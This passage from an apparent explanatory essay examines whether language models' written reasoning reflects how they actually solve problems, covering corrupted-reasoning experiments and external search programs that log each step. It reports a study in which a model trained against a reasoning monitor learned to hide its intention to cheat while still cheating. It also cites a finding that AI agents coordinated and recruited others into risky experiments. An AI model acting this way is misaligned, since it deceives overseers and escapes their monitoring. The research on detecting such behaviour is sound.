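In mathematics, swapped reasoning did not help. It was slightly worse than no reasoning on familiar problems and no better than guessing on harder ones, where correct reasoning helped greatly. It is unclear why swapped reasoning helps in mazes but not in mathematics.

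Even so, a correct answer was not a reliable sign of valid reasoning. At 23 steps, the reasoning behind 31.6% of the correct answers was invalid, although the network had seen only valid examples. More than half of these faulty texts had correct grammar and arithmetic, so a reader could have found the error only by comparing each step with the problem. A strict check can also reject too much. Every text from the networks with scrambled solutions failed it, even when everything after the opening was readable and the answers were as good as with correct reasoning.

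Examples of reasoning may also teach a network mostly how to set out an answer. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained a small language model on mathematics solutions after inserting errors into them. With errors in every solution, its accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%, the same as with correct solutions. Starting from eight three-line examples, all with wrong sums, gave 69.30%. So the quality of the reasoning a language model learns from may be a poor predictor of how well it will eventually solve problems.

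All these networks are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming that the largest language models behave the same way. People do learn useful things from the reasoning of larger models, which can reveal what an agent is trying to do even if some of the steps are invalid. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation, published by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in August 2026, that examined the raw reasoning of a large group of AI agents and reported that agents had coordinated with one another and recruited others into risky experiments.

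Training can remove information from a language model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's reasoning to catch it cheating. This worked well at first, because the reasoning often stated the intention to cheat. When they penalised such reasoning heavily in training, the model learned to hide its intention but still cheated often. A search tree doesn't have this weakness, because the planner's code records each step as it takes it, regardless of what training rewards.

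### Running the search outside the language model

Letting a language model propose steps while an ordinary program runs the search can give a more dependable record. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes such a system. When the model signals that a line of reasoning has failed, the program returns to an earlier point and deletes what came after it. The program can then insert a short note for the model to read before trying again. The note gives the first step of the failed attempt, the step that went wrong and the reason a checker rejected it, for example that a step in a puzzle must fill exactly one empty cell. Because the program writes the note, the account of the failure doesn't depend on the model describing its own mistake.

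BinProp, Press and Golubev's method for finding chess motifs, divides the work similarly, with a language model proposing motifs and ordinary code testing them. Anyone can rerun a motif and check the figures, but there is no record of why the language model proposed it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends this sort of mechanical check wherever possible, such as verifying arithmetic, testing constraints, checking formal proofs or replaying an agent's use of its tools. These checks show what the system did and whether each step was allowed, but not why the language model proposed one step before another, and that order sometimes decides the outcome.

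Suppose the hospital robot used such a system. The language model first proposes driving straight from D to W, and the program rejects this because no corridor connects them. The language model then proposes going through A, the program confirms that the plan works, and the search stops. The log proves that the plan is valid and shows why the direct route failed. But if the nurse asks "why not through B?", the log can't be used to answer, because the language model never proposed B. An ordinary planner could justify the choice by forcing the route through B and finding that it costs 7 instead of 5. But this robot went through A because the language model suggested A first, and it would have gone through B if the language model had suggested B first.
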